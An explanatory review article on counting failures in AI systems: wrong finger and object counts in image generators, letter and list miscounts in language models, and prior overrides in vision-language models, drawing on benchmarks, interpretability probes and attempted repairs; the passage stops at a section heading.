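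Another comparison varied the type of image pair but kept the prompts, the number of pairs and the DPO objective the same. FLUX.1-dev's original error rate was 41.7%. It was almost unchanged, at 41.5%, after training on pairs of separately generated pictures. It fell to 35.6% when the pairs were made by adding local errors to real photographs, and to 29.3% when the errors were added to generated pictures. A developer who had tried only separately generated pairs, the usual kind of preference data, could have concluded that preference training doesn't help with anatomy.

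The judge agreed with people in 82% of cases, and people found more errors than it did in three of the four models they rated. AI models are unreliable at counting fingers in pictures, and Burgess and colleagues found that they tend to overlook anatomical faults unless they get examples and better instructions. But the improvement doesn't depend on the judge, because people found an even larger drop in errors for FLUX.1-dev than the judge did.

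More than a quarter of the pictures from the repaired FLUX.1-dev still contained an error. More data or training the whole model might lower that rate, since Li and colleagues report results for only one size of dataset and trained only a small adapter. They found that when a particular starting noise led the original model to draw a severely deformed body part, the repaired model often deformed the same part, although less badly. It might separate fused fingers, for example, without producing a normal hand. The repaired model also sometimes drew a plausible hand that didn't match the gesture or the number in the prompt.

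### How recent models do on easier and harder poses

Hands were still a recognised weakness in mid-2026. *DigitCode* (August 2026) describes malformed hands as the most common fault in generated images and video. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) collected conspicuous errors from several sources. The errors it kept from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, were most often in hands and limbs. The scoring rules in *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes a newer image model, include a separate check that each visible hand has exactly five distinct fingers.

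Error rates vary greatly with the prompt. Li and colleagues also tested FLUX.1-dev on 1,250 descriptions of scenes from acrobatics, cosplay, dance, drama and film. The judge found anatomical errors in 22.3% of these pictures, about half the rate on HAF-Bench, where many prompts call for a specific gesture or a hand touching something else. The preference repair lowered the rate for these scenes to 17.6%. Some acrobatic and dance poses are also difficult, so the rate for a simple portrait may be even lower.

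In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX on complicated prompts describing several people or objects in detailed arrangements. They chose these generators, which had made better pictures than the alternatives in a trial. Participants examined 600 pictures, and the analysis used the answers of the 23 most reliable participants. A picture counted as free of defects if most of these participants found none.

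Only 18 pictures of people and hands were free of defects, compared with 136 pictures of objects and scenes. Hu and colleagues don't give the exact number of pictures in each group, but the size of their full collection limits the defect-free share to between 5.5% and 6.5% for people and hands and between 42% and 50% for objects and scenes.

The remaining 94% did not all have malformed hands, since participants could object to unreadable text, odd-looking objects or an artificial style. They found that Imagen's pictures in particular often looked computer-generated. The study shows that complicated pictures of people are much harder to get right than other complicated pictures, but it does not measure how often the fingers are wrong. Its generators and FLUX.1-dev are older than the best image models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes.

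## Drawing a requested number of objects

A prompt for a picture of a hand rarely gives the number of fingers, but image generators often draw the wrong number of objects even when the prompt gives it, as in "twelve rabbits". In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) asked 15 generators for 1 to 15 objects and had people count the results. A generator passed a prompt if at least one of its four pictures had the right number. The best generator, Google's Imagen 3, passed only 43% of the prompts. Almost every generator passed fewer than 10% of the prompts for 11 to 15 objects.

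### Training on exact counts

The most direct test of whether more data fixes this failure is a fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues. FLUX.1-dev's counting errors levelled off after the first 1,000 training pictures. They used artificial pictures because objects in photographs often overlap and large groups are rare. Each picture contained copies of one of 250 line drawings of animals, foods, flowers and other things. The copies were placed randomly without overlapping, and every number from 1 to 50 was equally common.

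Besides FLUX.1-dev, they trained two smaller generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large. The table shows how far each model missed the requested number of rabbits on average:

| Training pictures | SD 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) | SD 3.5 Large (8 billion) | FLUX.1-dev (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.88 | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| 5,000 | 4.38 | 3.73 | 4.30 |
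| 50,000 | 4.67 | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| 100,000 | 4.68 | 5.21 | 4.05 |
| 500,000 | 4.80 | 5.23 | 4.53 |

Both smaller models also got most of their improvement from the first 1,000 pictures, and SD 3.5 Large got worse with the two largest sets. The largest model was not clearly better than the others.

These averages combine very different results for small and large numbers. After training on 5,000 pictures, FLUX.1-dev drew exactly the right number of objects for 78% of requests up to 10, 19% of those between 10 and 20, and less than 4% of those above 20. Its overall accuracy was 20%, mainly because about four fifths of the requests were for 10 or more objects.

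A lack of variety in the training objects doesn't explain the plateau. A model trained only on elephants drew the right number of rabbits 22% of the time, about the same as one trained on 20 kinds of object.

The models were also poor at recognising numbers. Zhao and colleagues added noise to pictures of rabbits and tested which caption, from 1 rabbit to 50, best helped FLUX.1-dev predict the noise. After the model was trained on 5,000 pictures, the best caption had the right number 3.3% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. This is some evidence against an expression failure, but it is indirect because the test measures how well the model predicts noise.

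### Layouts in the starting noise

To look for a cause, Zhao and colleagues generated 300,000 pictures from 100 starting noises, using 3,000 prompts with each. Most of the noises were biased towards a particular number of objects. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, one noise tended to produce 23 and another 40. These biases were nearly the same in models trained on 5,000 and 100,000 pictures. Pictures made from the same noise also had objects in similar places. The researchers concluded that the noise determines the layout, while the prompt mainly determines what fills it.

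Training probably encourages this. Unless a training blend is almost pure noise, it already shows roughly where the objects are, so the network can lower its loss without using the number in the caption. When generation starts from pure noise, chance patterns may act as a faint layout. In line with this explanation, concentrating training on noisier blends raised exact accuracy from 20% to 25%.

The researchers' main repair puts a deliberate layout into the noise. A program chooses a box for each requested object and multiplies the noise inside the boxes by 0.1. During fine-tuning, the model learns to draw an object in each of these quieter boxes. Exact accuracy rose from 20.0% to 85.3%, and from 3.8% to 75.0% for requests for more than 30 objects. A gentler version raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3% on realistic scenes with two to six objects.

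However, the program does the counting, because it sets the number of boxes. The repair puts the right number of objects in the picture without teaching the model what the number in the prompt means. Listing every object separately in the prompt, which leaves the layout to the model, raised accuracy only to 25.8%.

### Whether the limit is in the architecture

Zhao and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that the limitation is "fundamentally architectural". They trained only rank-16 adapters, which allow at most 16 independent directions of change in each weight matrix, and stopped after 10,000 steps. Either limit could have raised the error floor.

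Some of their other results indicate that the adapters were large enough to teach a model to draw many separate objects. The noise repair reached 85.3% accuracy with the same training settings. Accuracy also rose when the training pictures filled a fixed grid cell by cell, so that each number always went with the same positions. FLUX.1-dev reached 35.5% and SD 3.5 Large 52.7%, compared with about 20% for random layouts. Turning a number into one of many possible random layouts is harder, and it may need more capacity or more training.

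Training a network from scratch avoids the adapter problem. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion networks of about 90 million parameters on pictures of one to ten spheres. Networks trained on 2,000 pictures were nearly perfect because they had memorised the pictures. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorise but too few for the networks to learn the general rule. It recovered with 100,000.

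Diffusion networks can learn to draw up to ten objects from data alone, at least in very simple pictures. This doesn't show that the same approach would work for 50 objects, or that 100,000 pictures would be enough to repair a large pretrained model, since Zhao and colleagues used as many as 500,000.

Jeong and colleagues also found that the loss kept falling smoothly while counting accuracy got worse, starting with the highest numbers of objects. The same thing happened when they trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 pictures. The same method made the model better at positioning objects relative to each other, such as placing one to the left of another. The training signal apparently rewards a convincing picture even when the number of objects is wrong.

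### A test of whether a model follows the number

A low exact score doesn't show whether a generator ignores the number or follows it imprecisely. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, separate these cases by changing the requested number while keeping the object and the starting noise the same. An invented example shows how the test works:

| Requested number | Model A draws | Model B draws |
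|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 14 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 |
| 25 | 17 | 14 |

Both models draw the wrong number of objects every time, but Model A draws more whenever the request is larger. Yue and Vance measure this with "order", the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the larger request produces more objects. Model A does this in all three pairs, so its order is 1. Model B draws fewer objects for 20 than for 12, more for 25 than for 20, and the same number for 12 and 25. Its order is therefore 1/2, the value expected from a model that ignores the requested number.

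They tested five models without any extra training on counts. People who didn't see the prompts counted pictures of 16 kinds of object:

| Model | Order, requests of 2–8 | Order, requests of 12–25 | Exactly right, requests of 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |
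| Simulated loose estimator | 0.85–0.92 | 0.72–0.80 | 5–7% |

The loose estimator in the last row multiplies each request by a random factor, so its count tends to rise with the requested number but is rarely exact. SD 3.5 Medium has almost the same exact score as this estimator, but its order score for requests above ten is close to chance. For each requested number above ten, its typical picture contained between 4.5 and 8.5 objects. FLUX.1-dev drew fewer objects as the requested number grew, and only one or two when that number was thirty.

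FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image, the two newest models, loosely followed the requested number up to twenty-five. The number of objects in their typical pictures rose to between 16 and 20, but both models did worse on comparisons that included thirty. Newer models aren't always better, since SDXL, the oldest of the five, scored higher on order than two later models. The exact ranking is uncertain because the test used only 16 kinds of object. For example, the 95% intervals for SD 3.5 Medium (0.43 to 0.69) and Qwen-Image (0.65 to 0.90) overlap.

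### What the noise fixes past ten

If the starting noise fixed the number of objects, changing the request but not the noise should leave the count roughly the same. Yue and Vance compared this change with several others in SD 3.5 Medium. In one of the others, they redrew the noise patterns finer than an eighth of the picture and kept the coarser ones.

An automatic detector produced the counts in the table. Layout similarity is the correlation between small greyscale versions of the two pictures, for requests of more than ten objects. The change in count is the average change in log(1 + number of objects), so a change of 0.51 would turn nine objects into about sixteen or five.

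| What changes | Layout similarity | Change in count, requests of 2–8 | Change in count, requests of 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| All the starting noise | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| The spelling ("12" for "twelve") | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Only the fine noise | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

For small requests, changing the requested number has by far the largest effect on how many objects are drawn, and in the right direction. Past ten, changing the number affects the count about as much as writing the same number in digits instead of words, and the larger request produces more objects in only about half the pairs. The layout stays similar, but almost any change shifts the count, including new fine noise that doesn't affect the layout.

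In SD 3.5 Medium, the coarse noise fixes the layout, but past ten objects it doesn't fix the count. This corrects the account by Zhao and colleagues, in which the noise determines both. Both studies may be right about their own models, because Zhao and colleagues tested a model after fine-tuning and found that the training strengthened its dependence on the noise.

The requested number does reach SD 3.5 Medium. A linear formula applied to one of the model's encodings of the prompt put an unfamiliar large number in the right order 89% of the time. Yue and Vance then tried to connect that number to the picture by training an adapter on 1,653 of the model's own pictures with counts of 12 to 30. The model learned to draw up to about twelve objects, the most common count in the training set. Past that, when people counted the objects, the adapter showed no clear advantage over one trained on the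 same pictures with shuffled numbers.

With the adapter trained on shuffled numbers, the model drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25. It could therefore draw large groups, but it lacked a link between a particular large number and a group of that size. Rewarding the model for correct small counts didn't create this link either. Two versions trained that way did better on requests for 2 to 8 objects but scored below 0.4 on order for larger requests.

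### Showing the number as a picture

Yue and Vance got SD 3.5 Medium to draw the requested number of objects much more often by starting it from a picture that showed that number. They arranged that many copies of the object in a grid and blended the picture with noise, using about 9% picture and 91% noise. The unchanged model then completed the remaining 31 of its 40 steps. For requests of 12 to 30 objects, people counted exactly the right number in 59% of the results, compared with 4% when only the prompt specified the number.

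Describing the same grid in words, as in "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four", produced the right number of objects at most 7% of the time by the detector's count. A grid of plain ellipses produced the right number 24% of the time, and a grid of the object itself did so 52% of the time. When the grid and the prompt had different numbers, the picture rarely matched the prompt.

This agrees with the repair by Zhao and colleagues, which also used a deliberate layout to supply the number. Other generators accept the layout as a set of boxes, and one of them, InstanceAssemble, drew the right number 68% of the time. Developers who need a large, exact number of objects can use a layout, but someone or something else has to produce it. Starting from a grid also made the pictures look worse.

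### Commercial systems and crowded pictures

Commercial systems also do worse as the requested number rises. Zhao and colleagues had people count the objects in 600 pictures from GPT-4o's image generator. The generator drew the right number every time for one to three objects, 92.5% of the time for four, 71% for five, between 55% and 65% for six to nine, and 12.5% for ten.

Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, extended the range to 100 objects and tested five commercial systems. Their main score uses three object detectors to estimate the count:

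score = 1 − |estimated count − requested count| / requested count

Unlike exact accuracy, the score gives partial credit, so drawing 15 objects instead of 20 would score 0.75. When the prompt named one kind of object, every commercial system scored below 0.75 for requests of 1 to 25 objects and no higher than 0.16 for requests of 76 to 100. FLUX.2 dev, an open model, fell from 0.56 to 0.08 between those ranges.

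The scores probably understate what the best current systems can do. The OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, and half the prompts deliberately asked for flaws such as blurry, cropped or merged objects. People also disagreed about the counts in very crowded pictures. Yue and Vance point out that a relative score can also favor a model that ignores the requested number. On their requests for 12 to 30 objects, a model that always draws 16 has an average relative error of 0.27, which is lower than the error of one version of their loose estimator, even though that estimator does follow the requested number.

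Wadhwa and colleagues propose that objects disappear when several compete for the same space. In their model, a picture has M regions, and each of n requested objects lands in one at random. Objects that share a region merge into one. When n is small compared with M, the expected number lost is approximately:

n(n − 1) / 2M

With 100 regions, a request for 10 objects loses about 0.4 objects on average, and a request for 20 loses about 1.8. Doubling the request roughly quadruples the loss because it roughly quadruples the number of pairs that can collide. If each object has a chance λ of being deliberately placed in an empty region, the expected loss is multiplied by about 1 − λ. A regular grid should therefore reduce the loss.

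Grids got the highest scores, averaging 0.45, compared with 0.31 for scene layouts and 0.32 for random ones. This fits the model, but objects in a grid may also be easier for the detectors to count. Collisions can't explain pictures with too many objects, or why SD 3.5 Medium draws fewer than nine objects for most large requests even though it has room for more than thirty.

### Image generators that plan or check their work

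Newer image generators can reason before they draw. OpenAI's system can also double-check its output, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes a planning stage that covers composition and spatial relationships. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons before drawing.

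Checking helps only if the generator sometimes draws the right number. Even with a perfect checker, a model that is right 4% of the time would need 25 attempts on average, and one that is right 21% of the time would need about five. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, as a checker, agreed with people on the number of leaflets in only 60% of clover pictures where the leaflets could be counted, although the prompts had asked for just three or four. Automatic checkers also understated the difference between two generators by 7.5 to 25 percentage points, so counting scores from an AI judge can mislead developers.

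Planning may help more, because a plan can give each object its own place. Yue and Vance's results suggest that the form of the plan matters. A set of boxes or a rough picture could supply the missing layout, but a longer written description might do little for a model like SD 3.5 Medium.

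## Counting letters and list items in text

Language models also miscount, even when the prompt contains everything they need to count. In the best-known example, models asked how many r's are in "strawberry" often answered two instead of three. They also miscount whole words in a list, and that failure needs a different explanation.

### How tokens hide letters

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, it might cut "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", numbered 4,110 and 15,717 (this cut and these numbers are invented, and real ones vary between models). The model then looks up a list of values, called an embedding, for each number, but the number 15,717 itself doesn't indicate that "berry" has two r's.

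The information isn't lost, however. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens. In "strawberry", one r in "straw" plus two in "berry" makes three. A model could therefore store the number of r's in each token and add them up, but it would have to learn those numbers from text that rarely mentions them.

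Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters how many letters a word has. Without reasoning, accuracy was 97.7% for English words that formed a single token and 46.2% for those that formed six or more. Words with more tokens are usually longer too, so this drop doesn't isolate the effect of tokens. A comparison with random strings of the same lengths is more informative, because these break into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for English words. Across all the benchmark's tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. The difficulty seems to come from packing many letters into each token, rather than from having many tokens.

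### When a transformer can count

Hidden letters can't explain why a model miscounts the items in a list, because counting items doesn't require looking inside the tokens. Another possibility is that the architecture is bad at counting. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied whether transformers can count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. The difficulty depends on the length of the sequence (n), the number of different tokens in the vocabulary (m), and the number of values in each token's embedding (d).

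If the embedding dimension d is at least the vocabulary size m, every token can have its own coordinate. With three tokens, the embeddings could be a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). For the sequence "a b a c a", equal attention to every position gives the average (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). Multiplying by the length, 5, gives the counts 3, 1 and 1. The model needs some information about position to get the length, because "a b" and "a b a b" have the same average.

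If d is smaller than m, the slots overlap and the count of one token affects the count of another. A second method avoids this by having the last token attend only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each gets 1/c of the attention. The layer's MLP, a block that processes each position separately, must then convert 1/c into c. This gets harder as counts grow, since 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only about 0.0004.

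The theorems make these ideas precise. They assume finite numerical precision and ignore normalisation layers:

| What the model counts | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The last token | One layer, one attention head, d ≥ m | An exact solution exists for any n, with an MLP of width d |
| The last token | The slot method, m ≥ 2d | On some inputs, the error grows at least as fast as √n |
| The last token | One layer, one head, d > log m | An exact solution exists, with an MLP whose width grows in proportion to n |
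| The last token | Any number of layers, with fixed limits on embeddings and weights | Some sequence of N + 1 tokens gives an error of at least N/2 − C·R/(m^(1/d) − 1) |
| The most common token | One layer, h heads, p bits of precision, an MLP of any size | d·h·p must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of m and n |
| The most common token | One layer, one head, d = m, precision growing with log n | An exact solution exists, with an MLP of width proportional to m² |
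| The most common token | Any number of layers, d < m | The output's sensitivity to small changes in the input must grow at least as fast as √n·m^(1/d)/R |

The fourth result is the closest to a general limit on counting. R is the maximum size of an embedding, and C combines the number of heads, the number of layers and the limits on the weights. If these and d stay fixed while the vocabulary grows, m^(1/d) grows too, and the guaranteed error approaches N/2. (The paper's commentary has m^(1/d) approaching 1, which is backwards, but the formula is right.)

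The limit is too weak for short lists, though, so the theorem can't explain why a model miscounts eleven words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, embeddings with 4,096 values, and R and C both equal to 1, the subtracted term is about 355, so the theorem guarantees an error only when N is above about 710. A larger C, which is likely in a real model, weakens the guarantee further.

Yehudai and colleagues also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as sequences grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training data contained more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, made much smaller errors, although these also grew with length. The researchers attribute this remaining growth to the architecture. But all four models are transformers of similar size, so the gap between them suggests training matters a great deal.

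*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports similar evidence. Small transformers learned to tell which of two symbols was more common in a string. Some trained on strings of up to 32 symbols still succeeded at 256. Large pretrained language models, answering without reasoning, failed the same task at 128 symbols. The task requires comparing two counts rather than stating one, but the results show that a transformer can learn to combine information from a whole sequence and that ordinary pretraining doesn't reliably teach it to.

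### Counting beyond the training range

A child who can count 50 apples and knows the next number can count 51. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, used only experiments to test whether transformers can do the same. Their models had one, two or four layers, were trained on sequences of up to 50 items, and gave a running count at every item.

The model also has to learn the words for 51 to 100. Training it to recite the numbers didn't help, and it scored 0% on the longer sequences. Chang and Bisk then started some counts at a higher number, for example counting from 41 to 90, so that the training data included all the number words but never more than 50 items in a sequence.

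Whether this worked depended on how the model represented position. The table shows accuracy beyond the training length for four-layer models, from the best of five runs. The second task restarts the count every ten items. The third keeps a separate count for each of ten symbols. No count exceeds ten, but the sequence is longer than any in training.

| Position method | Counting on to 100 | Restarting every ten | Separate count for each symbol |
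|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 12% | 100% |
| Fixed waves added to the embedding | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned values added to the embedding | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| RoPE | 99% | 12% | 53% |
| A single position value | 84% | 12% | 98% |

No method succeeded at all three tasks. RoPE, which adjusts attention according to the distance between positions, did best at counting on to 100, but it failed when the test sequences were four times as long as those in training. It also tends to favour nearby tokens, which Chang and Bisk suspect makes it harder to keep a separate count for each symbol.

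Older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, read one item at a time and carry a state forward. A single-layer LSTM succeeded at every task. The transformer's difficulty therefore comes partly from its inductive bias, since it processes all the items in parallel and has no built-in running total. This helps explain errors on lists longer than those in training, but it is a poor explanation for errors on lists of eleven words, which a pretrained model has presumably seen many times.

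### Seven models with the same lists

If a shared architectural limit caused most miscounting, different transformers should fail in similar ways. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt asked for the number of items in a list of 3 to 15. The table shows accuracy for four of the models on lists of common English words, with 20 lists of each length:

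| Model | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% | A nearby even number |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Too low, often an even number |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Too low |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Too low, often 8, 9 or 11 |

Qwen's results are especially hard to explain by list length alone, because it counted 14 items far more accurately than 11. It usually answered 12 for 11 items and 14 for 15. The base model already tended to give even answers. On lists of common words, its accuracy was 47 percentage points higher for 10, 12 and 14 items than for 11, 13 and 15, and the gap was 77 points after assistant training. Nobody has identified the training data responsible.

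The experiment also tested whether more tokens make a list harder to count. Some lists consisted of random strings, which had about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven models did better on these lists, by 7 to 24 percentage points. This rules out the simple explanation that more tokens make counting harder, but not every explanation based on the input, because random strings are also easier to tell apart. The result doesn't conflict with the findings on letters, because a model can count the items in a list without knowing how to spell them.

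Ait Hou and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the activations from just before each model answered. When a model had miscounted a list of common words, the probe recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time. These errors therefore look like expression failures.

The researchers also used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which answer ranks highest at that layer. In the Qwen and Gemma errors they examined, the correct digit ranked above the wrong one in the middle layers but fell below it in the late layers.

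The probe results have two weaknesses. First, each common word was generally one token, so a probe could get the count from the length of the prompt even if the model hadn't counted anything. Second, a probe fitted to lists of up to 10 items predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15, so it had not found a general counter.

### Whether the model uses the count

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced a similar error to particular layers. Five small models had to say how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and the two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe could recover the count almost perfectly from the first layer onward.

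The logit lens showed that the wrong answer appeared at the MLP in Llama 1B's layer 14. The leading number was 12 when the activations entered the layer and after the attention step, but 8 after the MLP. The two other failing models also had a late MLP that wrote the wrong answer. Venkatesh concludes that these MLPs overwrite a correct count, which would make this an expression failure too. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern for letters, in which the last two layers do the most to suppress the right answer.

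But in Llama 1B, the leading answer entering layer 14 was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, and the MLP replaced one wrong answer with another. Although the count was readable throughout, the leading answer did not follow it.

This is possible because a researcher fits the probe's weights, w, to find the count, while the model scores the answer "10" with its own weights, u. If w and u point in unrelated directions, the activations h can contain the exact count along w while u·h barely changes with the count.

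Venkatesh then set the output of layer 14's MLP to zero. The answer changed from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 or 15 words and stayed at 8 for lists of 9 to 11. No list got the right answer, so the MLP affected the output but was not simply hiding a correct count. In Llama 3B, the correct count seemed easier to recover. Replacing the late MLP's output with its average on lists of different words gave answers of 11, 11 and 13 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words. These tests of the models' internals used one prompt per condition, so the exact numbers may not hold for other wordings.

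### Repairs to the late layers

Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether they could correct the preference for even answers by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its contribution and halves its size. They tried this on odd-length lists that the models had miscounted and that had not been used to choose the layer. It fixed 20% of these errors for Qwen 32B and 25% for Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% for Gemma 27B.

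The repair also broke more of Qwen 32B's answers (182) than it corrected (84). Reversing the MLP evidently caused new errors because the MLP had contributed to right answers as well as wrong ones.

Qwen and Gemma make the same kind of error, but the repair for Qwen barely worked in Gemma. The final score for each number is the sum of contributions from many parts of the network, and different parts can lead two models to the same wrong number. Reversing one MLP helps only if that MLP contributes much to the error. A different repair, which shifted the activations directly towards those for the right count, fixed up to 28% of Gemma's errors, but it also reduced accuracy from 100% to 35% on a sample of lists that Gemma had counted correctly.

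Small samples can make such repairs look much better than they are. In an early test on eight Gemma errors, reversing an MLP appeared to fix about 69%, but it fixed 5.5% in the full test.

Training a repair may work better than reversing a layer by hand. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that counts are readable but poorly aligned with the weights that produce digits. Retraining only those weights gave 61 to 100% accuracy across four tasks when the model had to choose a digit, but 0% when it could write freely. A small adapter on the attention weights raised free-writing accuracy to 83%. The adapter changed earlier processing, so misaligned digit weights are probably not the whole cause.

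### Why writing out the steps works

A model can avoid counting in one step by writing out the word and keeping a tally:

s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y

This separates the letters, so they no longer share a token, and puts each running total into the text. As Boman explains, the model reads the tokens it has already written when it produces the next one. At each letter, it only has to check for an r and, if there is one, add one to the previous total. The final answer is a copy of the last total. The written tally does much the same job as the state a recurrent network carries forward.

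The method works for lists too. When Ait Hou and colleagues had Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B write out the items before answering, all three scored between 97% and 100%, and their bias toward even numbers disappeared. The models could evidently already go through a list and produce the next number in a count.

Writing out the list is a new calculation that would work even for a model with no internal count. This result therefore doesn't show that the model had the answer all along, although it is often taken as a sign of that. It shows that the failure comes from answering in one step, but not whether the model failed to compute the count or failed to express it.

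Models don't always count carefully when they reason. A version of Qwen 32B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got only 45% of the common-word lists right and kept the preference for even numbers. When Yehudai and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to reason step by step, it added items that weren't in the sequence or wrote as if it were running code.

Running code is more reliable, because a program stores "strawberry" as ten characters and can count the r's exactly. The model still has to call the tool when it needs it and copy the text correctly. Code, like a written tally, removes the error but doesn't improve the model's ability to count in one step.

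### How commercial models count

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* found that by November 2025 leading models could count the r's in "strawberry" but still made mistakes with misspelled and invented words.

The evidence is a handful of screenshots chosen because the models failed. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) also suggests that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself. If so, this targeted fix did little to help with other examples.

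A larger test comes from *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), published in September. Six commercial models answered five letter-counting questions 100 times each, with reasoning off and then on. Three of the questions used invented words such as "waspbewwy". The last column shows how often a model spelled out the word in its visible answer while reasoning was off:

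| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Spelled out the word, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even with reasoning off, the Claude models usually worked step by step in the answer itself, so their perfect scores are weak evidence that they can count letters in one step. GPT-5.4 rarely spelled out the word. With reasoning off, it found the three r's in "raspberry" in 95 of 100 attempts, but never found the three w's in "waspbewwy". Memorised answers may explain part of that difference, though GPT-5.4 was right at least 90% of the time on the other two invented words.

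Newer models have come out since, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably do at least as well on short words when they reason. Longer inputs are harder. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, GPT-5 with reasoning solved most of the tasks at 128 symbols, including the majority task, which models had failed without reasoning. Larni and colleagues asked open models to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words, which can require counting past a thousand characters. The best of them, GPT-OSS-20B, was right 6.75% of the time with reasoning.

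## Miscounting familiar things in pictures

Models that answer questions about pictures can miscount even when there are only four or five things to count. If a picture shows a puma with five legs, a model asked how many legs the puma has will often answer "four". This is a prior override, because the model answers with what is usually true of pumas rather than what the picture shows.

Researchers call these systems vision-language models. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector converts those into a form that a language model can process, and the language model answers the question. Information about the fifth leg could be lost at any of these stages. A better vision encoder would help if the current one fails to capture the leg, but not if the encoder captures it and the language model still answers "four".

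### The first broad measurement

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things and asked five leading models neutral questions about them, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" For their benchmark, VLMBias, they added a leg to 91 kinds of animal and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed the number of stars on flags, pieces on chessboards and rows on game boards. They also altered classic optical illusions and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

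The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual number. For animals, accuracy was 2.1%. The optical illusions raised the overall average because they came with yes-or-no questions, which a model could get right half the time by guessing. On the other six groups, the average was 11.4%.

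The expectation can come from the picture itself rather than from training data. In grids that the researchers had invented, 56% of the wrong answers gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about the other pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly 100% of the time for original pictures and 25.11% of the time for altered ones. A model could wrongly answer yes because it missed the fifth leg or because it ignored it, and this result doesn't show which happened.

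### Weak eyesight or a strong prior

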